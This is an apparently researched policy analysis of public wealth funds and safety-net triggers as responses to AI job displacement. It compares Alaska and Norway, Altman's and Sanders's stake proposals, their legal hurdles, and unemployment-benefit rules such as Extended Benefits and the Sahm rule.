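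The table's Alaskan figures come from the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026) and its overview, *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource*. The latest value of Norway's fund comes from NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026), and the spending figure comes from the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Revised National Budget* (2026).

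| | Alaska | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Source of money | At least 25% of the state's mineral royalties, and 50% on leases issued after 1979 | State oil and gas revenue that the budget doesn't use |
| Latest value | $91.9 billion (30 June 2026) | 22,014 billion kroner, about $2.5 trillion (30 September 2026) |
| Latest return | 12.42% in the year to June 2026 | 9.4% in the first half of 2026, then −0.5% in the third quarter |
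| Payout rule | At most 5% of the fund's average value over five years | About 3% of the fund's value, as a guide |
| Latest yearly payout | $4.0 billion for the year to June 2027 | 579 billion kroner for 2026, or 2.7% of the fund |
| Who gets it | The state budget, with part going to residents in cash | The state budget |
| Protection | The constitution protects the principal, but a simple majority of legislators can spend the earnings reserve | Parliament decides how much to use, and the 3% guide is a political commitment |

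Alaska's rule leaves out the most recent year, so legislators know the limit well in advance. The limit for the year to June 2027 is based on the fund's average value over the five years to June 2025, which was $79.9 billion. Five per cent of that is $4.0 billion, or about 4.3% of the fund's value this June.

Residents receive only a small part of this money directly. *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026) describes this year's payments, which began in October. The $1,000 dividends cost about $600 million, or 15% of the $4.0 billion. If Alaska paid out the full $4.0 billion, each recipient would get about $6,700. Most of the other 85% pays for public services in a state with no income tax or general sales tax, so residents also benefit indirectly.

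The size of the dividend used to depend on the fund's returns over the previous five years, and the highest payment under that formula was $2,072 in 2015. Legislators later decided to pay for both dividends and public services from the same yearly withdrawal, so a larger dividend now leaves less money for services. In 2025 they set the dividend at $1,000 in the budget bill, according to Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). They chose the same amount this year, although the fund had earned 12.42%. The constitution bars politicians from spending the fund's principal, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a dividend.

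It doesn't fully protect the fund from inflation either. The principal keeps its buying power only if legislators top it up from the earnings reserve, and last year they didn't approve the transfer of about $1.5 billion. The Alaska Current (2023) carried a warning that the reserve could run short within a couple of years if markets did badly, but strong markets have helped since then. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, which manages the fund, wants a constitutional amendment to merge the two accounts and limit the yearly withdrawal.

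Norway pays no citizen dividend, so its fund is a model only for saving and management. Its spending guideline follows the fund's expected real return. The government assumed a return of 4% in 2001 and lowered this to 3% from the 2018 budget, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026*. Spending this year is below the guideline, and the 608.4 billion kroner the government has proposed for 2027, reported in Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026), would also be under 3% of the fund's September value.

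A spending guideline based on the fund's value lets spending rise whenever markets do, even if the economy doesn't need it. The IMF (2025) thinks the 3% rule has served Norway well but worries about rising spending, and about spending more in good times, which makes booms bigger. An American fund full of AI shares would have the same problem, because its payments would be highest during an AI boom.

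Norway's parliament sets the legal framework for the country's wealth fund, the finance ministry is responsible for it, and the central bank runs it from day to day. The fund's managers voted at 6,899 shareholder meetings in the first half of 2026, but the fund invests only abroad, so the state doesn't use it to vote on how Norwegian companies are run. An American fund couldn't invest only abroad and still own much of the AI industry. If it held 5% of every large American company, its managers would have votes in firms that the government also regulates and buys from, and a president who could dismiss the managers could influence those votes.

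Both places also have few people to share the money with. Alaska's fund is worth about $124,000 per resident. A national fund would need about $40 trillion to match that for every U.S. citizen, which is more than the country produces in a year.

### Cash and work

A common worry about paying everyone is that people will stop working. Alaska has paid its dividend since 1982, so it offers the longest American record. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, used national survey data to estimate what would have happened without it. Nearly all Alaskans get the dividend, so the state has no group without it to use for comparison. The economists instead compared Alaska after payments began with a weighted average of other states, with the weights chosen so that the average resembled Alaska before 1982. To see how easily chance could produce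 the same result, they repeated the exercise for every other state as if it had introduced a dividend.

Employment in Alaska was 0.1 percentage points higher than in the comparison, which is effectively no change. The share of Alaskans working part-time was 1.8 points higher, an increase of 17%. It isn't clear from the study whether some people reduced their hours, others took part-time jobs when they otherwise wouldn't have worked, or both.

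Jones and Marinescu think that two effects roughly cancelled out. Evidence from lottery winners suggested that the extra income would lower employment by 1.7 points, while studies of local spending suggested that spending the dividend at local businesses would raise it by 1.0 point. Together, these estimates imply a drop of 0.7 points, which doesn't exactly match the result. In a 2018 study that compared Alaskans with one another, Feinberg and Kuehn did find that people worked less when they received more, but that method leaves out any jobs created by spending across the state.

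The spending effect may be weaker in a national scheme. Alaska's dividend brings in money from investments around the world, whereas a national fund built from taxes would first take money from American households and companies and only later pay some of it back.

The dividend is also too small to live on, at about $3,900 a year for an average family in the study. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman helped fund, tested a much larger payment. Starting in late 2020, it paid 1,000 randomly chosen people $1,000 a month for three years, and paid 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. All the participants were aged 21 to 40, had low incomes and lived in Texas or Illinois.

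In the 2024 version of *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported that the $1,000 payments lowered the share of people working or looking for work by 2 percentage points. Recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, and their yearly income apart from the payments was about $1,500 lower. That is about 12 cents for every dollar they received, so they were still far better off. They spent most of the extra time on leisure, and the researchers found no sign that they had moved to better jobs. A companion health study found that stress and food insecurity fell at first, but that these benefits soon faded.

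OpenResearch assigned the payments at random, so its trial is better evidence of how individuals respond to cash than the Alaska study is. But it can't measure the effect on local businesses, because 1,000 people spread over two states don't spend enough to create many jobs. The participants also knew the money would end after three years, which gave them a reason to keep their jobs, so a permanent payment of the same size might reduce work by more. Fewer hours of work would matter less, though, if AI left too few jobs for the people who wanted them.

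The trial paid $12,000 a year, and paying that to every citizen would require the $96 trillion fund. Any fund the US could build in the next decade or two would pay closer to Alaska's dividend, or less. There is little evidence that payments of that size would lead people to leave work, but they would also do little for someone who had lost a job.

### Bruenig's plan

Matt Bruenig, who runs the left-wing think tank People's Policy Project, answered many of OpenAI's open questions eight years earlier in *Social Wealth Fund for America* (2018). He proposed an American Solidarity Fund in which every adult would own one share. The government would add assets to the fund over time, partly through new levies and borrowing, and pay each shareholder an equal "universal basic dividend". Bruenig took the idea of a dividend from Alaska and drew on Norway's example of a large, professionally managed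 fund owned by the government.

Nobody could sell their share or give it away, so a young adult couldn't cash it in to pay for training or a deposit on a house. But if people could sell, those who most needed money would sell first, and richer people would end up with the shares. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies and let them trade the vouchers freely, and many people sold theirs cheaply. An individual account of the kind Gardels imagines would need a rule about selling.

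Limiting the fund to adults would give families with children less. A $1 trillion fund that paid out 4% a year would give each of about 250 million adult citizens $160, so a couple with two children would get $320. If children counted too, as they do in Alaska, each payment would fall to $125, but the family would get $500.

Bruenig mainly wanted to spread the ownership of capital, with or without AI. According to Gardels, the richest 10% own 93% of American equities. A fund that owned a tenth of the stock market would give everyone an equal share of that tenth, whichever companies profited from AI. The plan therefore depends less on AI companies doing well than OpenAI's version does, but the fund would have to be enormous to pay a meaningful dividend. It would also make the federal government one of the largest shareholders in most big companies, which Bruenig considers part of the plan's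 appeal, though many of his critics see it as the main reason to reject the plan.

### Buying shares while in debt

Norway and Alaska saved money from oil, but the federal government runs a large deficit. Any money it put into shares could instead reduce its borrowing.

Suppose the government borrows $1 trillion at 4.5% and buys shares that return 7%, while inflation is 3%. It pays out 4% of the fund, so each citizen receives $125. The interest costs $45 billion, or about $141 per citizen. The fund keeps the other $30 billion of its return, which maintains its buying power. The public is $25 billion better off, or $78 each, but no one receives that gain in cash. People would notice that their dividend is smaller than the interest they owe as taxpayers.

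The $25 billion is also uncertain. Shares usually return more than government bonds because they are riskier. They can lose a third of their value in a year, and the government would still owe the full $1 trillion if they did. Supporters of borrowing to buy shares, including Bruenig, reply that a government, unlike many private investors, can wait for prices to recover. That is true of a government with stable finances, but the federal government would have to carry the extra debt through recessions, when tax revenue falls and lawmakers would be tempted to sell shares at low prices.

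Paying for the fund with new taxes would avoid the added interest, but Congress could use that money to reduce the deficit instead, which has a guaranteed return because the government saves the interest. The fund makes more sense if companies hand over shares directly, since the government then has no cash to use for anything else unless it sells them.

Nicastro (2026), in *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*, argues that the government's record makes it unfit to manage more money. He cites $1.48 trillion of debt in state and local pension plans and the approaching insolvency of Social Security's trust fund. Both owe people fixed benefits and have too little money to pay them. A wealth fund that pays out only a percentage of its assets owes no fixed benefits, so it can't become insolvent in the same way. Alaska is better evidence for Nicastro's argument than his own examples,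 because its legislators didn't make the inflation transfer that preserves the fund's value, even though the fund had just earned over 12%.

### Equal payments and unequal losses

Equal payments are a poor way to compensate people who lose their jobs. A $1,000 dividend would replace about 2% of the lost wage for a worker who lost a $45,000 job to AI. The owner of the company that replaced her would also get $1,000. Paying every citizen that amount would cost $320 billion a year, and most of it would go to people AI had not harmed.

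Nobody would have to prove that AI had taken their job to receive the dividend. A graduate who never got a first job usually can't claim unemployment benefits, but would still receive it. People whose wages grew more slowly because of AI would receive it too, even though that loss would be almost impossible for an official to measure.

The same sum also matters more to people who own little. Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response*, cites federal survey data for 2024 showing that the middle fifth of American households by income averaged about $1,300 a year in interest, dividends, rent and other property income, while the top fifth averaged about $10,200. Three dividends of $1,000 would more than triple a middle-income family's property income and raise a rich family's by less than a third. Keithley campaigns for larger dividends in Alaska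 and opposes cutting them to pay for public services because the cuts hurt lower- and middle-income families most.

Congress could make the payments more progressive without restricting who receives them. If the dividend counted as taxable income, as Alaska's does, someone in the 37% tax bracket would owe $370 in tax on each $1,000, while someone with no other income would keep it all.

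## Who would put money or shares into the fund

OpenAI's blueprint leaves "policymakers and AI companies" to decide how to start the fund. Altman was far more specific in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, which proposed an American Equity Fund. Large companies would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year, and owners of private land would pay 2.5% of the land's value in dollars.

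The plans politicians discussed in 2026 would take shares only from AI companies. They differ mostly in how much of a company they would take and whether the company could refuse. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a law that would take a 50% stake in every large AI company.

### Altman's 2021 plan

Altman chose companies and land because he expected most wealth to be in them once machines did most of the work. He predicted that the cost of intelligence would halve every two years or faster in *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI*, a discussion with Korinek and the economist William Gale published by the Centre for the Governance of AI. A land tax is hard to escape because nobody can move land abroad. A company with no profits can still pay in shares instead of cash.

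He estimated that every adult would receive about $13,500 a year after a decade. He started with $50 trillion of American companies and $30 trillion of private land and assumed that both would double in value. He then took off 15%, because the new taxes would make these assets less attractive to own. With 250 million adults, the sum is

0.025 × 0.85 × ($100 trillion + $60 trillion) / 250 million = $13,600.

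Half of the $13,600 comes from the assumed doubling in values. At the values Altman started with, the same taxes would have paid $6,800. Since companies would pay in shares, each recipient would get about $8,500 of the $13,600 in shares and only $5,100 in cash. Someone who needed the money for rent would have to sell the shares. If everyone sold, about $2 trillion of shares would go on the market every year.

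The payment is so large because the plan would give out everything it collected each year. A fund that kept its capital and paid out 4% a year would need about $84 trillion to pay every adult $13,500. The other shareholders would bear the cost, because their part of each company would shrink by 2.5% a year. They would have 78% of their original stake after ten years and less than half after 28. Altman thought they could bear this if the tax stayed well below the rate at which companies grow. If a company grew 7% a year, the value of their shares would still rise by about 4.3% a year.

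The tax would give companies reasons to move abroad or stay private. Altman suggested taxing them according to how much of their revenue came from America, wherever they were based. Private companies with more than $1 billion of revenue could let the tax build up for a limited number of years until they went public. OpenAI is now such a company, and at a valuation of $852 billion it would owe $21.3 billion in shares each year.

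### The talks about company stakes

By 2025 Altman was proposing voluntary contributions instead of a tax. He first raised the idea of government stakes with Trump early that year, according to Fortune (2026), citing the news site NOTUS. By this June the talks centred on AI companies voluntarily giving shares, whose returns would go to a public purpose such as a dividend for every household.

Sanders announced his own plan in The New York Times on 1 June. Altman asked for a meeting and spent nearly an hour with him that week. Munis (2026) reported in *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’* that Altman agreed the public should own part of the AI companies but said he couldn't support 50%. The tax Altman proposed in 2021 would have taken more than 50%, though over a generation. Axios reported that people in the industry who favoured the idea had discussed stakes of 1% to 5%.

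On 5 June, Trump told reporters on Air Force One that the idea "almost becomes a partnership with the American public" and would make people rich. He did not commit to it, saying only that his administration would look into it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, read the remarks as essentially an endorsement of Sanders's reasoning. That reading is fair on the principle, but Trump was talking about voluntary stakes and did not say how large they would be or how the money would be shared.

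Trump's cabinet disagreed about where the shares should go. According to *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted a type of sovereign wealth fund, another name for a public wealth fund. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Those accounts would leave out nearly all the adults who might lose jobs to AI. While the owner is a child, the law also restricts the accounts to low-cost funds that track an index of American shares, so Congress would probably have to change the law before the accounts could hold shares in OpenAI.

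The most specific report came from the Financial Times, which wrote on 2 July that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake (Reuters, in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*, 2026). Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026) says Altman wanted other leading AI companies to give the same share, but Tom's Hardware noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that they were very preliminary (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*).

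The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, reviewed the proposals in August and found that nobody had released details of Trump's discussions as of July, according to Prokerala's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). By early December, neither OpenAI nor the White House had announced a deal, so the 5% remains a reported offer without published terms.

### What each stake would pay

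SiliconANGLE (2026) valued the 5% stake at $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March. OpenAI has since been raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation, which would make the same stake worth $62.5 billion. A small group of investors negotiated both valuations, and OpenAI's shares are still unlisted, so neither figure is a market price.

The table divides each stake among 340 million people, roughly the US population, and uses the 5% yearly payout in Sanders's bill. A 4% payout would lower the figures in the last column by a fifth.

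| Shares handed over | Value of the stake | Per person, once | Per person, each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $8.5 billion | $25 | $1.25 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $125 | $6.26 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $1.25 trillion | $62.5 billion | $184 | $9.19 |
| 5% of every company under Sanders's bill | $700 billion | $2,059 | $103 |
| 50% of every company under Sanders's bill | $7 trillion | $20,588 | $1,029 |

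The fund could make a one-off payment or yearly payments, but not both, because it can't pay out shares it has already sold. If OpenAI were the only donor, each person would get less than $10 a year. The number of companies that take part affects the payments more than OpenAI's exact valuation does. Sanders's estimate implies that the companies under his bill are worth about $14 trillion in total, and OpenAI's March value is only about 6% of that.

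The last two rows use June valuations, and Sanders's office has not published a list of the companies they include. By itself, the increase in OpenAI's valuation since March would add about $199 billion to Sanders's fund and $29 a year to each person's payment. If other AI companies have also gained value, the payment would be higher still, while a fall in AI shares would reduce it.

A single gift of 5% also equals about two years of the tax Altman proposed in 2021, but the tax would continue after that. The gift wouldn't cover companies founded later, so if a start-up founded in 2028 came to dominate the industry, the fund would own none of it unless the company chose to donate.

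### Sanders's 50% tax

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June. The bill quotes the blueprint's promise of a stake for every citizen as evidence that the industry supports such a fund. It would make each company issue new shares to the government, without payment, until the government held half of the total. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, and an existing 10% stake would fall to 5%. If the company instead gave away 5%, it would issue about 5.3 shares, and the 10% stake would fall to 9.5%.

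A company with more than $200 million a year in AI sales would owe the tax. The bill covers AI data centres, the chips and computers that run AI, advanced robotics, and models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. It would reach chipmakers and cloud companies as well as developers such as OpenAI. A company with $199 million of AI sales would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe half its shares, so firms near the threshold could turn away customers to stay below it. A tax that started at a small percentage and rose with sales would give them much less reason to do so.

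Companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI business within 90 days, and the tax would then apply only to that part. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta use the same data centres, staff and software for AI and their other products, so they could hardly separate them in time. AT&T had about two years to separate its local telephone companies after it agreed to the split in 1982. The bill would also bar an AI company from belonging to a firm in another line of business. Read literally, this might force Microsoft to give up its large stake in OpenAI.

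The bill would charge the tax again whenever a company issued new shares, although Sanders calls it one-time. For every new share an investor or employee received, the government would get one too. Suppose the fund owns half of a company worth $200 billion, and the company raises $20 billion from new investors. The company is then worth $220 billion. The fund must still own half, so its stake grows from $100 billion to $110 billion, which in effect gives it half of the new money. The new investors own $20 billion, and the earlier private owners are left with $90 billion, down from $100 billion.

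This rule stops a company from shrinking the public's stake by issuing more shares. But it would be expensive for developers that, like OpenAI, depend on investors to cover their losses. Because the bill doesn't tax debt, they would have a strong reason to borrow instead, which would make them more likely to fail in a downturn. Congress could exempt shares sold for cash at a fair price, because the company gains the cash and the fund's holding doesn't lose value.

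Critics quoted by Columbia Gorge News called the plan "nutty" and warned that AI companies would move abroad. Under the bill, a company that moved would still count as American if its old shareholders owned most of it, or if its managers stayed in the US along with at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income. A company with substantial business in its new home country could still avoid this, and founders who set up abroad from the beginning might too. The bill's definition covers "any corporation", including foreign ones, but the Treasury would find it hard to make a company in Taiwan or China issue shares.

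Sanders's bill had no cosponsors when he introduced it. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. Like Casar's token tax, it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January.

### The missing cash

The $1,000 payment is less certain than the shares. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his office's press release, says a 5% annual dividend could pay that much to everyone in America. Under the bill, Congress would have to pass spending legislation to release the money, and could spend some or all of it on health care, education or housing instead.

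The fund might not have the cash either. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from the companies' dividends, but acknowledged that many AI companies make no profit. To give the fund $350 billion a year, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends, because the private owners of the other half would receive the same amount. Large American companies pay average dividends of little more than 1% of their market value. At 1%, the fund would receive $70 billion, enough for about $206 per person.

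Selling shares could cover the difference. The bill provides only that no payment "shall require" a sale, so the managers might be free to sell some shares, although Roll Call reported that the fund would not be allowed to. They would need to find buyers for up to $280 billion of AI shares a year, and each sale would reduce the public's ownership. Altman's 2021 plan would have let individuals decide whether to sell their shares or keep them.

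The $7 trillion estimate also assumes that share prices would stay at their current level. Altman allowed for a 15% fall when he proposed a much lower tax rate. A fall of that size would reduce Sanders's proposed payment to about $875, and the shares might well fall further if investors expected half of any new capital to go to the fund.

Sanders responded to the risk of losses by saying that Americans can't lose money on shares they haven't bought, and his office said the companies would bear any losses. But the public would own half the shares, so it would bear half of any fall in their value, even though it had put in no cash. The government would also give up some of the tax it now collects on dividends and capital gains from those shares. The lost tax would be far less than the value of the shares, especially because many of the current owners are exempt from tax.

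### Who would vote the shares

Sanders wants the fund to provide influence over the companies as well as money. A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote all the fund's shares and elect as many directors to each company's board as those votes allowed. The bill sets five goals for these directors: workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could pursue these goals even when it cost shareholders money, and nobody could sue them for it.

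Half the shares would usually give the commission control, and would let it block any decision that needed a majority. In a company with thousands of other shareholders, it would win nearly every vote because some of the others never vote. Founders of several technology companies keep control through special shares with extra votes. The bill would give the fund half of each class of shares, including those, so the founders would lose their majority.

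The president would choose the commissioners from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. But the minority party would have no list, so when one party controlled both chambers it would pick all the candidates, including those who weren't its members. The president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. The Supreme Court has weakened such protections since 2020, so a president might be able to dismiss commissioners more freely than the bill allows.

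The bill is stricter about private interests. Commissioners and their families could not own shares in the companies, and commissioners could not take a job with one for five years after leaving. The commission would publish its votes at least every quarter. It could not use its shares to coordinate competing companies. However, a single owner with directors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would need unusual discipline to keep what it learned at one company from affecting its votes at another.

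Trump's and OpenAI's version has no published rules on any of this, as Fortune (2026) pointed out in June. A 5% stake without votes would give the public no say in how an AI company behaves. Roll Call reported that Sanders wants to go further than Altman and give the public the power to stop AI developments that could cause harm.

The bill's two aims can conflict. If the commission stopped a company from replacing a million workers, the company would probably earn less and the dividend would shrink. Sanders would accept that trade-off, but voters who relied on the $1,000 a year might not. A future commission could then come under pressure to approve the layoffs that Sanders wants it to prevent.

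### Gifts, taxes and the Constitution

Even a voluntary gift would probably need a new law. Axios reported that a deal with the AI companies would likely take an act of Congress, and Fortune described it as an open question whether the government can accept donated shares under current law. One existing statute lets the Treasury accept gifts such as shares, but only if it sells them and uses the proceeds to reduce the national debt, which would defeat the purpose of a wealth fund.

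Even if Trump's lawyers found another way to accept the shares, the Constitution bars the government from paying out Treasury money without Congress's approval. OpenAI could avoid both problems by giving the shares to a private trust that paid citizens directly. But the public would not own the trust, and OpenAI would write its rules.

Sanders's compulsory transfer would face a harder legal test. The Congressional Research Service thinks companies or shareholders could challenge it in court. Their most obvious argument is that the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes. In a 2015 case, *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, the Supreme Court ruled that officials could not make raisin growers hand over part of their crop without compensating them. Shareholders would argue that the same principle applies to shares.

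The government would reply that this is a tax, and that nobody receives compensation for paying a tax. The bill calls it an excise tax, which Congress can charge on particular activities. Challengers could answer that it is really a tax on owning property, and therefore a direct tax. The Constitution requires Congress to divide direct taxes among the states by population, which would be absurd here because Mississippi would owe as much per resident as California. Courts have rarely considered a federal tax that companies can pay only in their own shares, so nobody can be confident how they would rule.

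Altman's 2021 plan might be easier to defend on the first point if it let any company pay in cash instead of shares, since it would then look more like an ordinary tax. But it would still be a yearly tax on the value of property, including land, so the argument about dividing the tax among the states would be at least as strong.

Gifts avoid these arguments only if they are voluntary. When the Financial Times published its report, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. A company in that position may feel unable to refuse a request for shares, even without a threat. A tax with a published rate at least treats all companies alike and lets each one challenge its bill.

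### A shareholder that also regulates

Axios noted that a government with shares in OpenAI would have an interest in any decision to limit a model's release. In *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), it calculated that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and argued that the government would want such companies to grow.

The size of the government's stake would heavily affect its incentive to approve a dangerous model. If it owned 5% of OpenAI, valued at $852 billion, and a safety ruling cut that value by 10%, it would lose about $4.3 billion, less than a thousandth of what it spends in a year. A sensible official would not approve a dangerous model to avoid that loss. If the government owned half of a $14 trillion industry and the whole industry fell by 10%, it would lose $700 billion, and every American's yearly payment would fall by about $103.

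The government already has an interest in company profits because it takes 21% of them in corporate tax, so a 5% stake would add less to that interest than it may seem. But the tax applies to every profitable company, while a stake in one developer gives officials a reason to favour it over rivals in procurement, export permits and safety reviews. Altman's version would remove most of that reason if all the other leading developers agreed to give equal stakes. New competitors would still be at a disadvantage, since the fund would own nothing in them and could lose money if they succeeded.

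Taking non-voting shares would limit political interference in how the companies are run, but the government would still gain when the shares rose in value. Congress could reduce this conflict of interest by giving the shares to an agency with no role in AI policy and letting regulators work without regard to the fund. Sanders's commission partly fits this description because it would not issue licences or safety rules, but it would sit inside the Treasury and the president would choose its members.

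Supporters of public ownership think critics underrate its benefits. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that government stakes in large companies can bring "civic dividends" as well as money. A public director could hear about a risky plan before the company carried it out, while an outside regulator might learn of it only afterwards. But Congress could get much of this advantage without making the government a part-owner, for example by passing a law that places inspectors inside the companies.

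### Bailouts and the Intel stake

A government stake might also lead investors to expect a rescue if an AI company failed. In Prospect, the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman suggests that the companies could treat public stakes as a form of insurance. A shareholder has no legal duty to save a company, and a government that paid nothing for its shares has no money to recover. Pressure for a rescue would come from the people who received the payments, and it would depend on the amount, since many people would protest at losing $1,000 a year but few would notice losing $6.

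Sanders's bill would bar the fund from rescuing an insolvent AI company, but Congress could still use other money. Lenders might therefore still expect a rescue and charge AI companies less interest than their risk justifies. A larger safeguard would be to invest the fund across the whole economy, as Norway invests its fund across world markets, so that one developer's failure would hardly affect the payment.

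The nearest American precedent is the chipmaker Intel. The government took a 9.9% stake in August 2025 and has announced plans for stakes in dozens of other companies since last year, according to CFR's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. It paid about $8.9 billion for the Intel shares, using grants it had already awarded to the company. By July 2026 the share price had risen by nearly 400%, Axios reported, so the stake was worth more than $40 billion, about as much as 5% of OpenAI at its March valuation.

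Taxpayers gained from the rise, but it is little evidence that officials can choose good investments, because chip shares in general had risen sharply. The deal is also a weak legal precedent for OpenAI, because Congress had provided the money through the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises American chip factories, and Intel's shares already had a market price. The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters.

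Citizens have not received any income from the government's gain on its Intel stake. Intel stopped paying dividends in 2024, and the deal included no plan to share the proceeds with the public. The stake was worth more than $100 per American by July, but citizens could be paid that money only if the government sold the shares and Congress decided to distribute the proceeds.

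## Benefits that expand when AI displaces workers

Public stakes in AI companies would pay out slowly, but people who lose their jobs need money within weeks. The blueprint therefore proposes what OpenAI calls adaptive safety nets. Governments would first make existing programmes, such as unemployment insurance, SNAP, Social Security and Medicaid, "fully functional, accessible, and responsive" (quoted in Reason, 2026). They would then add a temporary package of larger unemployment benefits, quick cash, wage insurance and training vouchers, which would start and stop at preset thresholds.

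The order is sensible because most of the extra help would reach people through the existing programmes, and someone who can't get the ordinary unemployment benefit wouldn't get a larger one either.

### Unemployment insurance today

Each state runs its own unemployment insurance under federal rules and decides who qualifies, how much it pays and for how long. The usual maximum is 26 weeks. Only about one in four unemployed people receive benefits, and in some states fewer than 13% do, according to an opinion article in Common Dreams. These figures understate the share of laid-off workers who receive benefits, since only about half of the unemployed lost a job. The rest quit or are looking for work for the first time or after time away, and mostly don't qualify. But many people who qualify also get nothing because the complicated application puts them off, according to Equitable Growth's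 *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*.

Unemployment benefits vary widely by state. One of the retailer's support workers earned $45,000 a year, or $865 a week. A state that replaced half her pay for 26 weeks would pay her $11,250. In 2025 Florida paid at most $275 a week for 12 weeks, so she would have received 32% of her weekly pay, for a total of $3,300.

The pandemic showed how badly the unemployment insurance system copes with sudden demand. Anthropic (2026), in its economic policy framework, says that many states still use old computer systems, which took months to deliver emergency extensions and made billions of dollars of improper payments. In 2020 Congress added a flat $600 a week to every recipient's benefits, largely because states couldn't quickly calculate a supplement based on each person's wage. Most recipients received more than they had earned at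 work. An automatic trigger would remove the wait for Congress, but states could still need months to reprogram their computers.

NELP's *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026), from a workers' rights group, argues that policymakers can prepare without knowing how many jobs AI will take. These repairs would be useful in any recession. Yet, as Equitable Growth notes, Congress made deep cuts to SNAP and Medicaid in the 2025 budget law. Both programmes are also on OpenAI's list. The law also requires many adults on Medicaid to do 80 hours a month of work, study or volunteering, starting by January 2027, so someone who loses a job to AI could lose health cover too.

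Expanding benefits quickly also risks fraud. *Dem policymakers plan to exploit AI job fears*, from the conservative American Enterprise Institute (AEI), warns that reviving the pandemic programme for self-employed and other uncovered workers would invite it. The Government Accountability Office put fraud across all pandemic unemployment benefits at $100 billion to $135 billion. AEI would instead merge 70 smaller programmes, worth more than $115 billion a year, into a grant that states could spend flexibly. But OpenAI mainly wants the safety net to grow when unemployment rises, which a fixed grant doesn't do.

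### Extended Benefits

A law that expands benefits automatically would have to specify a statistic, a threshold, an area and a rule for when the extra benefits end. The US has had one since 1970, the Extended Benefits programme. A state pays up to 13 more weeks of benefits when its insured unemployment rate averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least 20% higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years. This rate is the number of people claiming regular state benefits divided by the number of jobs the insurance covers.

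This rate stays low wherever few people claim. If 25% of unemployed people claim, ordinary unemployment has to reach roughly 20% before the insured rate reaches 5%. If only 13% claim, it has to reach about 38%. The states with the weakest insurance are therefore the least likely to extend it. People who use up their regular benefits also drop out of the count, so the rate can fall even if none of them has found work.

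States can add a second test based on the ordinary unemployment rate. Workers can then get 13 extra weeks of benefits when the three-month average reaches 6.5%, or 20 when it reaches 8%, as long as the rate is at least 10% higher than in the same months of either of the previous two years. Many states haven't adopted this test permanently, partly because they normally pay half the cost of the extra weeks.

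Anthropic concludes that the programme can start late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to add emergency extensions. It favours extending benefits automatically, on the same terms in every state. In October, Senate Democrats introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which would set minimum federal standards and cover more kinds of workers. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5%. That threshold is high. In the recession that began in December 2007, national unemployment took 15 months to pass 8.5%.

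### The Sahm rule

In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed a much faster rule, to start automatic cash payments early in a recession. It compares the average unemployment rate over the latest three months with the lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months:

signal = latest three-month average − lowest three-month average of the previous year.

A result of 0.5 percentage points or more suggests that a recession has begun. The rule measures the change in unemployment, so it can work whether the normal rate is 4% or 6%.

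Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from about 4.5% in late 2025, so the rule is far from its threshold. If the three-month average was also about 4.0%, the rule would trigger only if that average had been 3.5% or lower at some point in the past year.

Suppose unemployment now rises by 0.1 points a month. It would be 4.4% in March, 4.5% in April and 4.6% in May, bringing the three-month average to 4.5% for the first time. The government would publish the May figure in early June, six months after the increase began. By then about a million more people would be unemployed. At the same pace, unemployment would take more than three more years to reach the 8.5% threshold in the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act.

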